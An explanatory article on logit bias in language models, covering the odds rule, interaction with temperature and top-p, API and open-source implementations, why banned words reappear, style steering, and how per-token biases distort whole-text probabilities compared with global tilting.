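# Logit bias in language models, and its relation to importance sampling and off-policy training

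## What is a logit, and what does adding a bias to it do?

Logit bias steers a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without retraining it. A language model writes text one small unit at a time, and before each unit it computes a score for everything it could write next. Logit bias adds fixed numbers to some of those scores, making some words more likely and others less likely. Developers use it to forbid a word, limit an answer to a few options, or shorten a model's output. Researchers also use it to make rare outputs common enough to study, and to vary the outputs they train a model on.

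Text generated with a logit bias follows a different probability distribution from the model's own. Importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution so that they describe another, can in principle correct for the difference. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored outputs, must account for the difference when those outputs were generated with a bias. Both topics depend on what a bias does at a single generation step.

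### From scores to text

The units are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model produces one real number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With z(k) for the logit of token k, the probability of k is

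p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. "All" is 1.35 times as likely as "the" because its logit is 0.3 higher and exp(0.3) is 1.35. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

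A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop goes on until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. In the same example, once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77 as the next word, so the model continues with "all the" in about 0.44 × 0.77 = 34% of cases. The same multiplication gives the probability of a complete text y with tokens y1 to yn:

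p(y) = p(y1) × p(y2 | y1) × … × p(end | y1 … yn),

where the bar means "given". Such products shrink fast. A text of 500 tokens, each of which had a 90% chance when its turn came, has a probability of about 10⁻²³. For this reason people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature is a number T by which the sampler divides every logit before softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits and favours the leading tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 10 the four tokens are almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up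 to a chosen share, discards the rest, and rescales what remains. With a share of 0.9, the sampler drops "that" from the example and rescales the other three tokens to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

### The odds rule

A logit bias is a number b that the sampler adds to a token's logit before these steps. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, a list with one bias for each token in the vocabulary. The sampler adds these biases to the logits at every step, whatever the text so far, and most of them can be zero. The model does not change. Below, p is the base model and q is the biased model.

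Suppose only token k has a bias. Its exponential grows from exp(z(k)) to e^b × exp(z(k)), and all the other exponentials stay as they were. Dividing everything by the old sum gives

q(k) = e^b × p(k) / Z for the biased token,

q(j) = p(j) / Z for every other token j,

with Z = 1 + (e^b − 1) × p(k).

Z is the normaliser, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Two facts follow. Every unbiased token shrinks or grows by the same factor 1/Z, so the ratios among them stay exactly as they were. And if one divides the probability that k appears by the probability that it does not, Z cancels:

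q(k) / (1 − q(k)) = e^b × p(k) / (1 − p(k)).

A token's odds are its probability p divided by 1 − p. In statistics, "logit" means the logarithm of the odds. A language model's logit is a raw score that generally doesn't equal the token's log-odds, but adding a bias b to the score adds exactly b to the log-odds. The bias therefore multiplies the token's odds by e^b, whatever those odds were.

In the toy example, adding a bias of +2 to the logit for "your" multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and raises its probability from 15% to 56%. The probability of "all" falls from 44% to 23% and that of "the" from 33% to 17%, but "all" is still 1.35 times as likely as "the".

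How much a given bias changes a probability depends on where the token starts.

| Probability without bias | Odds | Odds after +2 | Probability after +2 | Probability after −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0074 | 0.73% | 0.014% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.075 | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.82 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 9 | 66.5 | 98.5% | 55% |

For a rare token, odds and probability are nearly equal, so the probability also grows almost 7.4-fold, but at 0.73% the token is still rare. A token at 90% gains only 8.5 percentage points. The largest gain in percentage points is in between, for a token that goes from 27% to 73%. Because the model's probability for a token changes with every word before it, the same bias can have little effect at one point in a text and a large effect a few words later. In a help article on the setting, OpenAI gives the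 example of a bias of +5 on the token "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and advises a smaller value if the word then appears too often. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, which is enough to take a token from 1% to 60%.

When several tokens are biased, the normaliser becomes Z = Σ p(j) × exp(b(j)), where b(j) is the bias on token j. Tokens with the same bias keep the same ratio of probabilities, which is useful for classification. Suppose a model labelling a review gives "positive" a probability of 6% and "negative" 2%, with the rest spread over other ways to begin a reply. Adding the same large bias to both words raises them to about 75% and 25%, which keeps their 3:1 ratio and leaves almost no probability for other tokens.

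A very large bias effectively bans a token or forces its selection. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference document for one of the company's programming interfaces, allows values from −100 to 100 and says that the two extremes "should result in a ban or exclusive selection". By the odds rule, a bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by e^−100, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A token with a probability of 99.99% has odds of about 10,000 to 1, and this bias reduces them to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so in practice the token will never be drawn. A strict ban needs a bias of minus infinity, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit some probability above zero. A bias of −100 on every token would change nothing, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

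Banning a token redistributes its probability among the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. Banning "all" in the toy example leaves "the" at 59%, "your" at 26% and "that" at 15%. The ban applies only to that token, so a model can still spell out the word with other tokens.

### The bias that reaches a chosen probability

The odds rule also runs backwards. To bring a token from probability p to a chosen probability t, the factor e^b has to equal the new odds divided by the old odds. Taking logarithms gives

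b = log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p)),

the new log-odds minus the old log-odds. Raising a token from 1% to 50% takes 0 − (−4.6) = 4.6. Going on from 50% to 99% takes another 4.6, and starting from 0.1% instead of 1% raises the cost of reaching 50% to 6.9. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of a rare token adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a training method meant to make a model try more varied lines of reasoning. At the ends of sentences where the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, a small auxiliary network picks a connective such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "However". The sampler then computes the bias that would raise that word's probability to 50% at that point. In practice, the method uses a shortcut for rare tokens, replacing the old log-odds with log p, and sets any negative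 bias to zero so that it never lowers the chosen word's probability.

The shortcut is accurate for rare tokens, where Yang and colleagues need it most. With a target of 50%, it raises a token that starts at 1% to 50.3%, but it raises one that starts at 40% to 62.5%. Yang and colleagues say the cut-off at zero leaves alone any token already above the target. This is true of the exact formula but not of the shortcut, which gives a bias of −log p when the target is 50%. That bias is positive for every p below one, so a token that starts at 60% rises to 71%. The error probably matters little in their setting, where several continuations compete and no single connective is likely to dominate, but the exact formula is a better choice for common tokens.

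A bias recomputed at each step can bring a token to a target probability every time, but a fixed bias can do this from only one starting probability. For example, the bias that raises a token from 1% to 50% raises one at 0.1% to only 9%, and one at 10% to 92%.

### Bias and temperature together

Yang and colleagues add the bias first, then divide by the temperature, then apply top-k and top-p. In that order the temperature divides the bias along with everything else:

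(z(k) + b) / T = z(k) / T + b / T.

Adding a bias b before dividing the logits by the temperature T has the same effect as adding b/T after the division, so it multiplies the token's odds at that temperature by e^(b/T). At T = 0.5, a bias of +2 acts as +4 and multiplies the odds by 55 instead of 7.4. At T = 2, it acts as +1 and multiplies them by 2.7. The target formula needs a matching correction. If p and t are probabilities at temperature T, the required bias is T times the difference in their log-odds, so going from 1% to 50% at T = 0.5 takes a bias of 2.3. Yang and colleagues sample at T = 1 during training, so they need no correction. If a program adds the bias after the division, it multiplies the odds by e^b at any temperature.

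Near zero temperature, a bias has almost no effect unless it changes which token has the highest logit. In the toy example, the logit for "the" is 0.3 below the logit for "all", so under greedy decoding a bias of 0.2 on "the" has no effect, while a bias of 0.4 makes "the" certain to be chosen.

Top-p creates a different kind of side effect because it selects which tokens to keep after the bias has changed their probabilities. With a threshold of 0.9 and no bias, "your" is kept and "that" is dropped. A bias of +2 on "that" raises its probability to 39%, and "that", "all" and "the" together now exceed 90%, so "your" is dropped even though its logit hasn't changed. Softmax preserves the ratios between the probabilities of unbiased tokens, but a cut-off applied afterwards can change them.

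### KL divergence and reinforcement learning

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p it is KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), the average log-ratio over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of q and p. For the bias of +2 on "your", KL(q‖p) is 0.46 and KL(p‖q) is 0.37. With "all" banned, KL(q‖p) is 0.59, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because the base model often produces a word that the biased model never will. For whole texts, Cohen and colleagues use the fact that the divergence equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over texts drawn from the first distribution. There are infinitely many possible texts, so nobody can add up the terms for all of them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini,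 Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual alternative of sampling texts from the first distribution and averaging their log-ratios. Single log-ratios can be negative, so an estimate from a few samples can be negative even though the true value cannot.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and scoring the result. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the model's distribution over next tokens, and therefore over whole completions of a prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a rollout in this setting as one prompt and one completion. The reward is a number that scores the rollout, usually as a whole. It may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or from an automatic check, such as the one Cohen and colleagues use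 for mathematics problems, which gives 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then shifts the policy towards rollouts that scored well. Yang and colleagues, for example, sample ten completions per prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. An update makes the tokens of above-average completions more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. Many methods also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. Yang and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the penalty.

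## How is a bias set in practice, and why do banned words come back?

The odds rule gives the exact effect of a bias on a token. But people who set a bias usually care about a word or an idea, which a model can often express with other tokens.

### Which services accept a bias

In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, a developer sends a map from token IDs to bias values with the prompt. A token ID is a token's number in the model's vocabulary. The numbering depends on the model, so OpenAI advises developers to look up each ID with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. IDs copied from another model may bias unrelated words.

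OpenAI's help article says logit bias works only on "supported" models, but does not list them. Support is doubtful for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In mid-2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models do not accept. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless reasoning is off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. The guide does not mention logit bias. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *We need a logit_bias parameter* treats the setting as a feature request for the Gemini interface.

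A service may also accept a bias without applying it. In *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that GPT-4o answered "No" when asked whether a carrot is a fruit, despite a bias of +100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No". A working bias of +100 would have made the model write "Yes" over and over, so the same request is a quick test of any service.

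In 2024, researchers combined logit biases with returned log-probabilities to learn facts about hosted models that the providers had kept private. Providers then restricted using the two together.

### The order of operations

Anyone who runs an open model can set a bias without a provider's permission. Two open-source programs for running models, vLLM and llama.cpp, support this. vLLM takes the same kind of map as OpenAI and clips values to OpenAI's range of −100 to 100. llama.cpp takes a token ID followed by a signed number. For example, "15043+1" makes " Hello" more likely, according to the manual page for Debian's *llama-server*. llama.cpp also allows a bias of minus infinity, which its option for ignoring the end-of-text token uses.

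The order in which a program adjusts the logits affects the result. vLLM applies bans first, then the bias, then penalties on repeated tokens, then temperature, and finally cut-offs such as top-k and top-p. Two of the penalties subtract a number from the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which leaves the size of the bias unchanged. The third, the repetition penalty, divides a positive logit by a constant and multiplies a negative one by it, which rescales the bias. With a constant of 1.25, a repeated token with a logit of 3 falls to 2.4. If a bias of +2 first raises the logit to 5, the penalty reduces it to 4, so the bias adds only 1.6.

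By default, llama.cpp applies temperature last, after top-k and top-p. Its manual page doesn't list where the bias is applied, but even if both llama.cpp and vLLM apply it first, identical settings can give different distributions. This happens in the four-token example from Jurafsky and Martin with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p share of 0.9. In vLLM, temperature comes before top-p and raises "all" and "the" to a combined 91.5%, so top-p drops "your". A bias of +0.2 on "your" brings it back at 9.6%. In llama.cpp, top-p is applied before temperature sharpens the probabilities and keeps "your" with or without the bias, so the same bias only raises it from 6.7% to 9.6%.

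By default, vLLM computes the log-probabilities it returns before it applies the bias. The value returned for a sampled token is therefore its log-probability under the base model p, although the token was drawn from the biased model q. An earlier version of the sampler returned the adjusted values, and a setting still makes them available. Anyone who plans to reweight the samples later needs to know which of the two was recorded.

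### One word, several tokens

Latitude's article *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives the fullest example of a banned word coming back. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text game in which players can ban words from their stories. When the company asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the capital of France, the token " Paris", with a leading space, had a probability of 41%, and " par" had 13%. GPT-3 has no single token for the lower-case " paris" and writes it as " par" followed by "is", so banning the token " Paris" doesn't block it.

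A bias of −1 lowered " Paris" to 20.1%, close to the 20.6% that the odds rule predicts. " Paris" was still slightly more likely than " par", at 18%, and Latitude ran the model at temperature zero, so the answer did not change. With a bias of −10, GPT-3 answered " paris". By the odds rule, removing " Paris" raises " par" from 13% to about 22%. If "is" always follows " par", banning " Paris" reduces the chance of naming the city from 54% to 22% under ordinary sampling. At temperature zero, the ban changes only the capital letter. After Latitude suppressed " par" as well, the model wrote "France is a country".

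A word can have several single-token forms. "Suddenly" has three in GPT-3's vocabulary: capitalised with a leading space, capitalised without one, and lower-case with one. When a player bans a word, AI Dungeon finds all such forms in the vocabulary and gives each a bias of −100. An earlier version of OpenAI's help article showed how to keep "pot" out of a recipe by banning one token ID. The current version shows how to ban the word both with and without a leading space.

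The model can still build the word from several tokens. "Suddenly" has eight letters and seven places to cut it, so there would be 2⁷ = 128 ways to write it if every fragment were a token. A model rarely uses the unusual splits because its tokenizer cut the training text in one standard way, but a ban removes the standard split and leaves the others available.

AI Dungeon deals with words that are split into several tokens by also making the first token less likely. Latitude, the game's developer, admits that this can block acceptable but rare words. For example, banning " par" to block " paris" also blocks every other word that GPT-3 starts with " par".

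vLLM has a separate option for forbidden words that avoids this damage. It compares the latest tokens with the beginning of the forbidden sequence and blocks only the last token, and only when that token would complete the word. So " par" stays available, and so does "is" everywhere except after " par". The vLLM code for this follows two components of Hugging Face's Transformers library, one that biases sequences of tokens and one that bans them.

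The drawback is that the block applies only after the model has started the word. In the Paris example, about 22% of outputs would begin with " par", usually as the start of " paris", and the model would then have to finish them some other way, perhaps with a misspelling or an unrelated word. Grammar masks, which allow only tokens that keep the output in a required format, can cause the same problem.

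### Synonyms

Even if a ban catches every spelling of a word, the model can still express the same idea in other words. In OpenAI's example, a model that can't write "pot" in a soup recipe may write "saucepan" instead. Tokens that were already likely gain the most from the ban, and they tend to fit the same place in the sentence. If "pot" has a probability of 60% and "saucepan" and "large" have 10% each, banning "pot" raises the other two to 25% each, and "large" may well lead to "large saucepan".

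Banning a word sometimes changes the whole continuation. With "time" banned, the model in OpenAI's earlier article continued "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. AI21's *Logit bias*, the documentation for an older family of models whose tokens could span several words, gives another example. The model first completed "Life is like" with "a box of chocolates", but wrote "riding a bicycle" after a bias of −100 was applied to the single token for "a box of".

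### Choosing words by counting them

Changing a quality such as politeness takes biases on many words at once, and someone has to choose them. Cohen and colleagues learn the biases from rewards. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, choose the words by counting them in labelled texts. To make a model write at an elementary reading level, for example, they give each token the score

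s = log-odds of the token in elementary texts − log-odds of the token in all the other texts.

This formula has the same form as the one for the bias that reaches a chosen probability. If a token were as common in the model's output as in the other texts, a bias of s would make it as common as in the elementary texts. An and colleagues use s only to rank tokens, after dividing it by its estimated standard error. The division lowers the scores of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. For example, in two collections of equal size, a token that occurs 20 times in one and 10 times in the other has an s of about 0.7 and a final score of 1.8. With 2,000 and 1,000 occurrences, s is the same but the final score is 18.

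At each step, the sampler takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by final score and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. If those 50 had a combined probability of 50%, the bias raises it to 82%. The same token can receive the bias at one step but not the next, depending on the other candidates, so a fixed map from token IDs to biases cannot reproduce the method.

An and colleagues tested it on two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, using versions not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o classified each text into one of three reading levels or one of three levels of politeness. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that use extra trained models to adjust logits.

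| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt | 37.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Bias of +1.5 | 84.5% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% |

The prompt is a weak baseline here because models without instruction training often fail to follow instructions. The 84.5% is also somewhat optimistic, because An and colleagues tried four bias sizes on that task and kept the best. A bias of 1.0 gave only 64.7%, and accuracy fell again at 2.0 and 2.5, which they attribute to words that fit the style but not the sentence. Three human readers recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones.

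Still, it matters which tokens get which scores. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they used the scores for advanced text to aim for elementary text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

The effect on fluency was mixed. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, improved from 12.0 with prompting to 8.9 on the reading task for the larger model, but worsened from 18.6 to 25.9 on politeness. The method did less well at producing toxic text, which tested whether it could control a rarer quality, and the judge recognised only 38% of the texts meant to be toxic.

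### Suppressing "wait" in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they check a step, or "Alternatively" before they try another approach. One such token can begin a whole passage, so a bias against it can remove far more text than the word itself.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a test of a logit penalty on eight expressions: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, answers became shorter while accuracy stayed about the same at every level. Failures from excessive reflection or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of all wrong answers, other failures rose from 14% to 63%, so the penalty mostly replaced one kind of failure with another.

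*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports a similar result for models in the style of DeepSeek's R1, on text, image and video tasks. Suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" shortened the reasoning without making the models less useful overall. This evidence doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning, because a model that can't write "wait" may still check its work in other words.

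*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this kind of displacement. The method targets pauses in which a model rechecks a correct step only to confirm it. The words that open these pauses tend to have lower probabilities than those that open other kinds of reflection, so the sampler suppresses "wait" only where its probability is below a threshold. Thresholds of up to 0.3 shortened the output while maintaining performance. Some useful checks also begin with a low-probability "Wait", but when the sampler suppressed that word, other likely tokens could still start the check. The method must also suppress both "Wait" and "wait", because the lower-case form often follows "But".

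A moderate fixed penalty already has some of this selectivity. By the odds rule, a bias of −3 lowers the probability of "wait" from 20% to 1.2%, but from 95% only to 49%. A bias of −100 removes the word in both cases.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes a penalty for the opposite fault, in which a model drops one approach after another without exploring any of them properly. The sampler subtracts a constant from the logits of words such as "alternatively" for a set number of tokens after each new line of thought begins, then lifts the penalty so that the model can switch. The constants tested ranged from 3, which divides a word's odds by 20, to 20, which effectively bans the word.

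*SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that this penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 28.9% to 31.3%, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. An instruction to explore each idea thoroughly gave 29.0%. The paper attributes the penalty's small effect to the fact that it applies regardless of context, so it discourages a switch even when the current idea has become hopeless. The paper's own method, which intervenes when a model abandons a promising idea, reached 40.0%.

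## How does a per-token bias change the probability of whole texts?

The odds rule applies to a single step, but generating a text takes many steps. A bias on one token changes the probability of every text in which that token was a candidate at some step, including texts that do not contain it.

### From one step to a whole text

At step t, the biased model gives the token y_t its base probability, times exp(b(y_t)), divided by that step's normaliser Z_t. Multiplying these probabilities over a text of n tokens, with the end marker counted as the last one, gives

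q(y) = p(y) × exp(B(y)) / (Z1 × Z2 × … × Zn),

where B(y) = b(y1) + … + b(yn) is the text's total bias. The total bias depends only on the tokens in the text. The normalisers also depend on the tokens the model could have written instead.

A toy model with four possible texts can show the effect. It writes two tokens and stops. The first token is A or B, with probability 50% each. After A, the second token is X or Y, also with probability 50% each. After B, X has probability 1% and Y has 99%. Adding a bias of log 4 (about 1.39) to X's logit multiplies the odds of X by 4 after either first token.

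X is not a candidate at the first step, so the normaliser there is 1 and the biased model still starts with A half the time. After A, the normaliser is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the probability of X rises from 50% to 80%. After B, the normaliser is 1.03, and the probability of X rises from 1% to 3.9%.

### Normalising once

One could instead apply the total bias to whole texts and normalise only at the end. The result is the globally tilted distribution

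p*(y) = p(y) × exp(B(y)) / Z*,

where Z* is the sum of p(y) × exp(B(y)) over all texts. In the toy model, Z* is 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.495 = 1.765.

| Text | Base model p | Factor from the bias | Product of normalisers | Biased model q | Globally tilted p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AX | 25% | 4 | 2.5 | 40% | 56.7% |
| AY | 25% | 1 | 2.5 | 10% | 14.2% |
| BX | 0.5% | 4 | 1.03 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
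| BY | 49.5% | 1 | 1.03 | 48.1% | 28.0% |
| All texts starting with A | 50% | | | 50% | 70.8% |
| All texts containing X | 25.5% | | | 41.9% | 57.8% |

Under p*, about 71% of texts start with A, because A leads to X far more often than B does. The most likely text also differs between the two distributions. It is BY under q and AX under p*.

This pattern arises because the odds rule applies to individual tokens under q but to whole texts under p*. The odds that a text contains X rise from 0.34 in the base model to 1.37 under p*, exactly four times as high, but only to 0.72 under q. Texts with the same total bias also keep their ratio under p*. For example, neither AY nor BY contains a biased token, and AY is about half as likely as BY in both the base model and p*. Under q, AY is only about a fifth as likely as BY, because it loses probability to X, which was a likely alternative to Y after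 A.

Dividing one formula by the other gives

q(y) / p*(y) = Z* / (Z1 × Z2 × … × Zn).

So q and p* agree when the product of the normalisers is the same for every text. That product must equal Z*, because both distributions add up to one. The product is always the same for single-token answers, such as the review labels in the earlier classification example. It would also be the same in the toy model if X were equally likely after A and after B. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, make the same comparison for top-k and top-p sampling, where the normaliser at each step is the share of probability that the cut-off keeps. They call step-by-step normalisation local and whole-text normalisation global.

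A global tilt such as p* gives the best possible trade-off between a reward and the KL divergence from the base model, a standard result that Cohen and colleagues use. If the reward is the total bias, no other distribution with the same average total bias as p* is closer to the base model. In the toy model, q raises the share of texts with X to 41.9% at a KL divergence of 0.11. A weaker global tilt, which multiplies the odds of such texts by 2.1 instead of 4, reaches the same share at a KL divergence of 0.06.

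### The soft value

A model that writes one token at a time can represent p*, because every distribution over texts has next-token probabilities, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves. The probability of a next token is the total probability of all texts that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the text so far.

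For p*, each of those sums runs over p(y) × exp(B(y)). Everything that the text so far has already fixed cancels, and what remains for a next token k after a text s is

p*(k | s) = p(k | s) × exp(b(k)) × V(s, k) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens).

V(s, k), the soft value of token k, is the average of the exponential of the total bias on the tokens after k, taken over the base model's continuations of s followed by k. The biased model's formula is the same but omits V, which is equivalent to setting V to 1 for every token.

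In the toy model, A has a soft value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and B has 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03. Weighting the two equal first-step probabilities by these values gives A a share of 2.5 / 3.53, the 71% in the table. The missing correction to the logits is log V. Adding log 2.5 − log 1.03 = 0.89 to the logit of A at the first step, on top of the bias on X, would make the biased model match p* exactly.

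The numbers 2.5 and 1.03 appeared earlier as the normalisers of the second step. With one step left, the soft value of a text so far is the next normaliser. The sampler computes this normaliser only after choosing A, and then divides the second token's weights by it. To follow p*, the sampler would have to compute it one step earlier and multiply A's weight by it.

When more steps remain, the soft value of a text so far is a sum over the possible next tokens. Each term is the token's base probability times exp(its bias) times the soft value of the text with that token added. A finished text has a soft value of 1. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) identifies this recursion with the soft Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning. Solving it means working backwards from the end of every possible text, so the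 amount of computation grows exponentially with length. With the 50,432-token vocabulary that Gareev and colleagues used, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

A language model's own logits reflect what is likely to follow. Blondel and colleagues show that a model trained to predict the next token can in principle match any distribution over whole texts, so the probability it gives an opening already accounts for all the ways the text might continue. Training does not account for a bias that the sampler adds later, so the bias changes how likely each continuation is but leaves the probabilities of the openings unchanged.

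Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, derive the same missing factor, which they call the future correction, for token scores that vary with context. They note that leaving it out is harmless only at the last token. Their bound on the error from omitting it grows with the number of tokens still to come, so it allows the largest errors at the earliest tokens. The bound is of little use for estimating the size of the error. For a whole text, it grows with the square of the length, and at 500 tokens it exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, unless every bias is smaller than about 0.000008.

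Temperature creates the same gap without any bias. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and renormalises at every step, while the power distribution squares the probabilities of whole texts and normalises once. In the unbiased toy model, the low temperature leaves A at 50%, but the power distribution lowers it to 34%, because A's half of the probability is split between two texts and nearly all of B's half belongs to one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the power distribution as favouring tokens with few but likely continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that low-temperature sampling and the power distribution differ at each token only by a factor for the expected likelihood of what follows, which is the counterpart of the soft value.

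### Bans and forced tokens

The contrast is easier to interpret when X is banned. Every text that contains X then has a weight of zero, and every other text has a weight equal to its base probability, so p* is the base model conditioned on "no X". Sampling from p* is equivalent to sampling freely from the base model and discarding every text that contains X.

The biased model still starts with A half the time and then always writes Y, so AY and BY each have a probability of 50%. Sampling from the original model and discarding texts that contain X gives a different split. This removes half of the texts that start with A but only 1% of those that start with B, so 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.495) = 34% of the remaining texts start with A.

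The soft value also simplifies to the probability that the base model, sampled without the mask, would finish the text without breaking the ban. This is 50% after A and 99% after B. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) calls it the survival probability and proves that masking and conditioning give the same probabilities at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same survival probability. In the paper's example, one opening has a probability of 60% and leads to an allowed text 10% of the time, while the other has a probability of 40% and leads to one 1% of the time. Masking leaves the second opening at 40%, while conditioning cuts it to 6.25%.

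Alpay and Senturk also bound the KL divergence at one step by the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and the lowest survival probability. In the toy model, the bound is log(0.99 / 0.5) = 0.68, while the true divergence at the first step is 0.06. The ratio doesn't depend on how likely each token is, so a single unlikely token with a low survival probability can make the bound large while hardly changing the text.

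Unlike a fixed ban, a grammar mask forbids different tokens at different steps, but the arithmetic is the same. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, with the requirement that exactly one of them be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the original model, so conditioning on validity gives each a probability of 1/3. The mask instead gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because the first digit is still 1 half the time, and 100 is then the only valid string left. In a similar example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one of 17 valid strings gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

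Forcing a token distorts the probabilities in the opposite direction, and by more. In the toy model, a bias of +100 on X makes the model write AX and BX half the time each, whereas 98% of the base model's own texts with X start with A and only 2% start with B. Cohen and colleagues distinguish between intervening on a token, as the bias does here, and conditioning on it. Intervening means letting the base model write the beginning, inserting the token, and letting the model continue. Conditioning means asking which beginnings usually come before that token. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a bias to collect examples of something rare, because the forced texts can be very different from the natural ones.

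### The label bias problem

Researchers found the same fault in older sequence models that labelled each item of an input, such as each word with its part of speech, and normalised their scores at every step. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) named it the label bias problem.

Lafferty and colleagues give the example of a model that has to distinguish "rib" from "rob", with one chain of states for each word. The letter r fits both words, so each chain receives about half of the probability. The next letter, i, fits only "rib". But the state on the "rob" chain has only one exit, and normalising at that state gives the exit a probability of 100% whatever the letter is. The model therefore ignores the only letter that distinguishes the two words. Lafferty and colleagues describe this using the researcher Léon Bottou's phrase "conservation of score mass", which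 means that all the probability that arrives at a state has to leave through its exits, however badly they fit the letter.

A ban produces such states. Once the toy model has written A, a ban on X leaves Y as the only possible next token, so all the probability of A goes to A followed by Y. None of it is redistributed to B.

Lafferty and colleagues proposed the conditional random field to solve this problem. It scores a whole sequence of labels and normalises once, as p* does. On noisy artificial data built around "rib" and "rob", which they designed to expose the problem, it made errors in 4.6% of cases, against 42% for the step-by-step model. When the models labelled the words of real English sentences with parts of speech, the error rates were 5.55% for the conditional random field and 6.37% for the step-by-step model.

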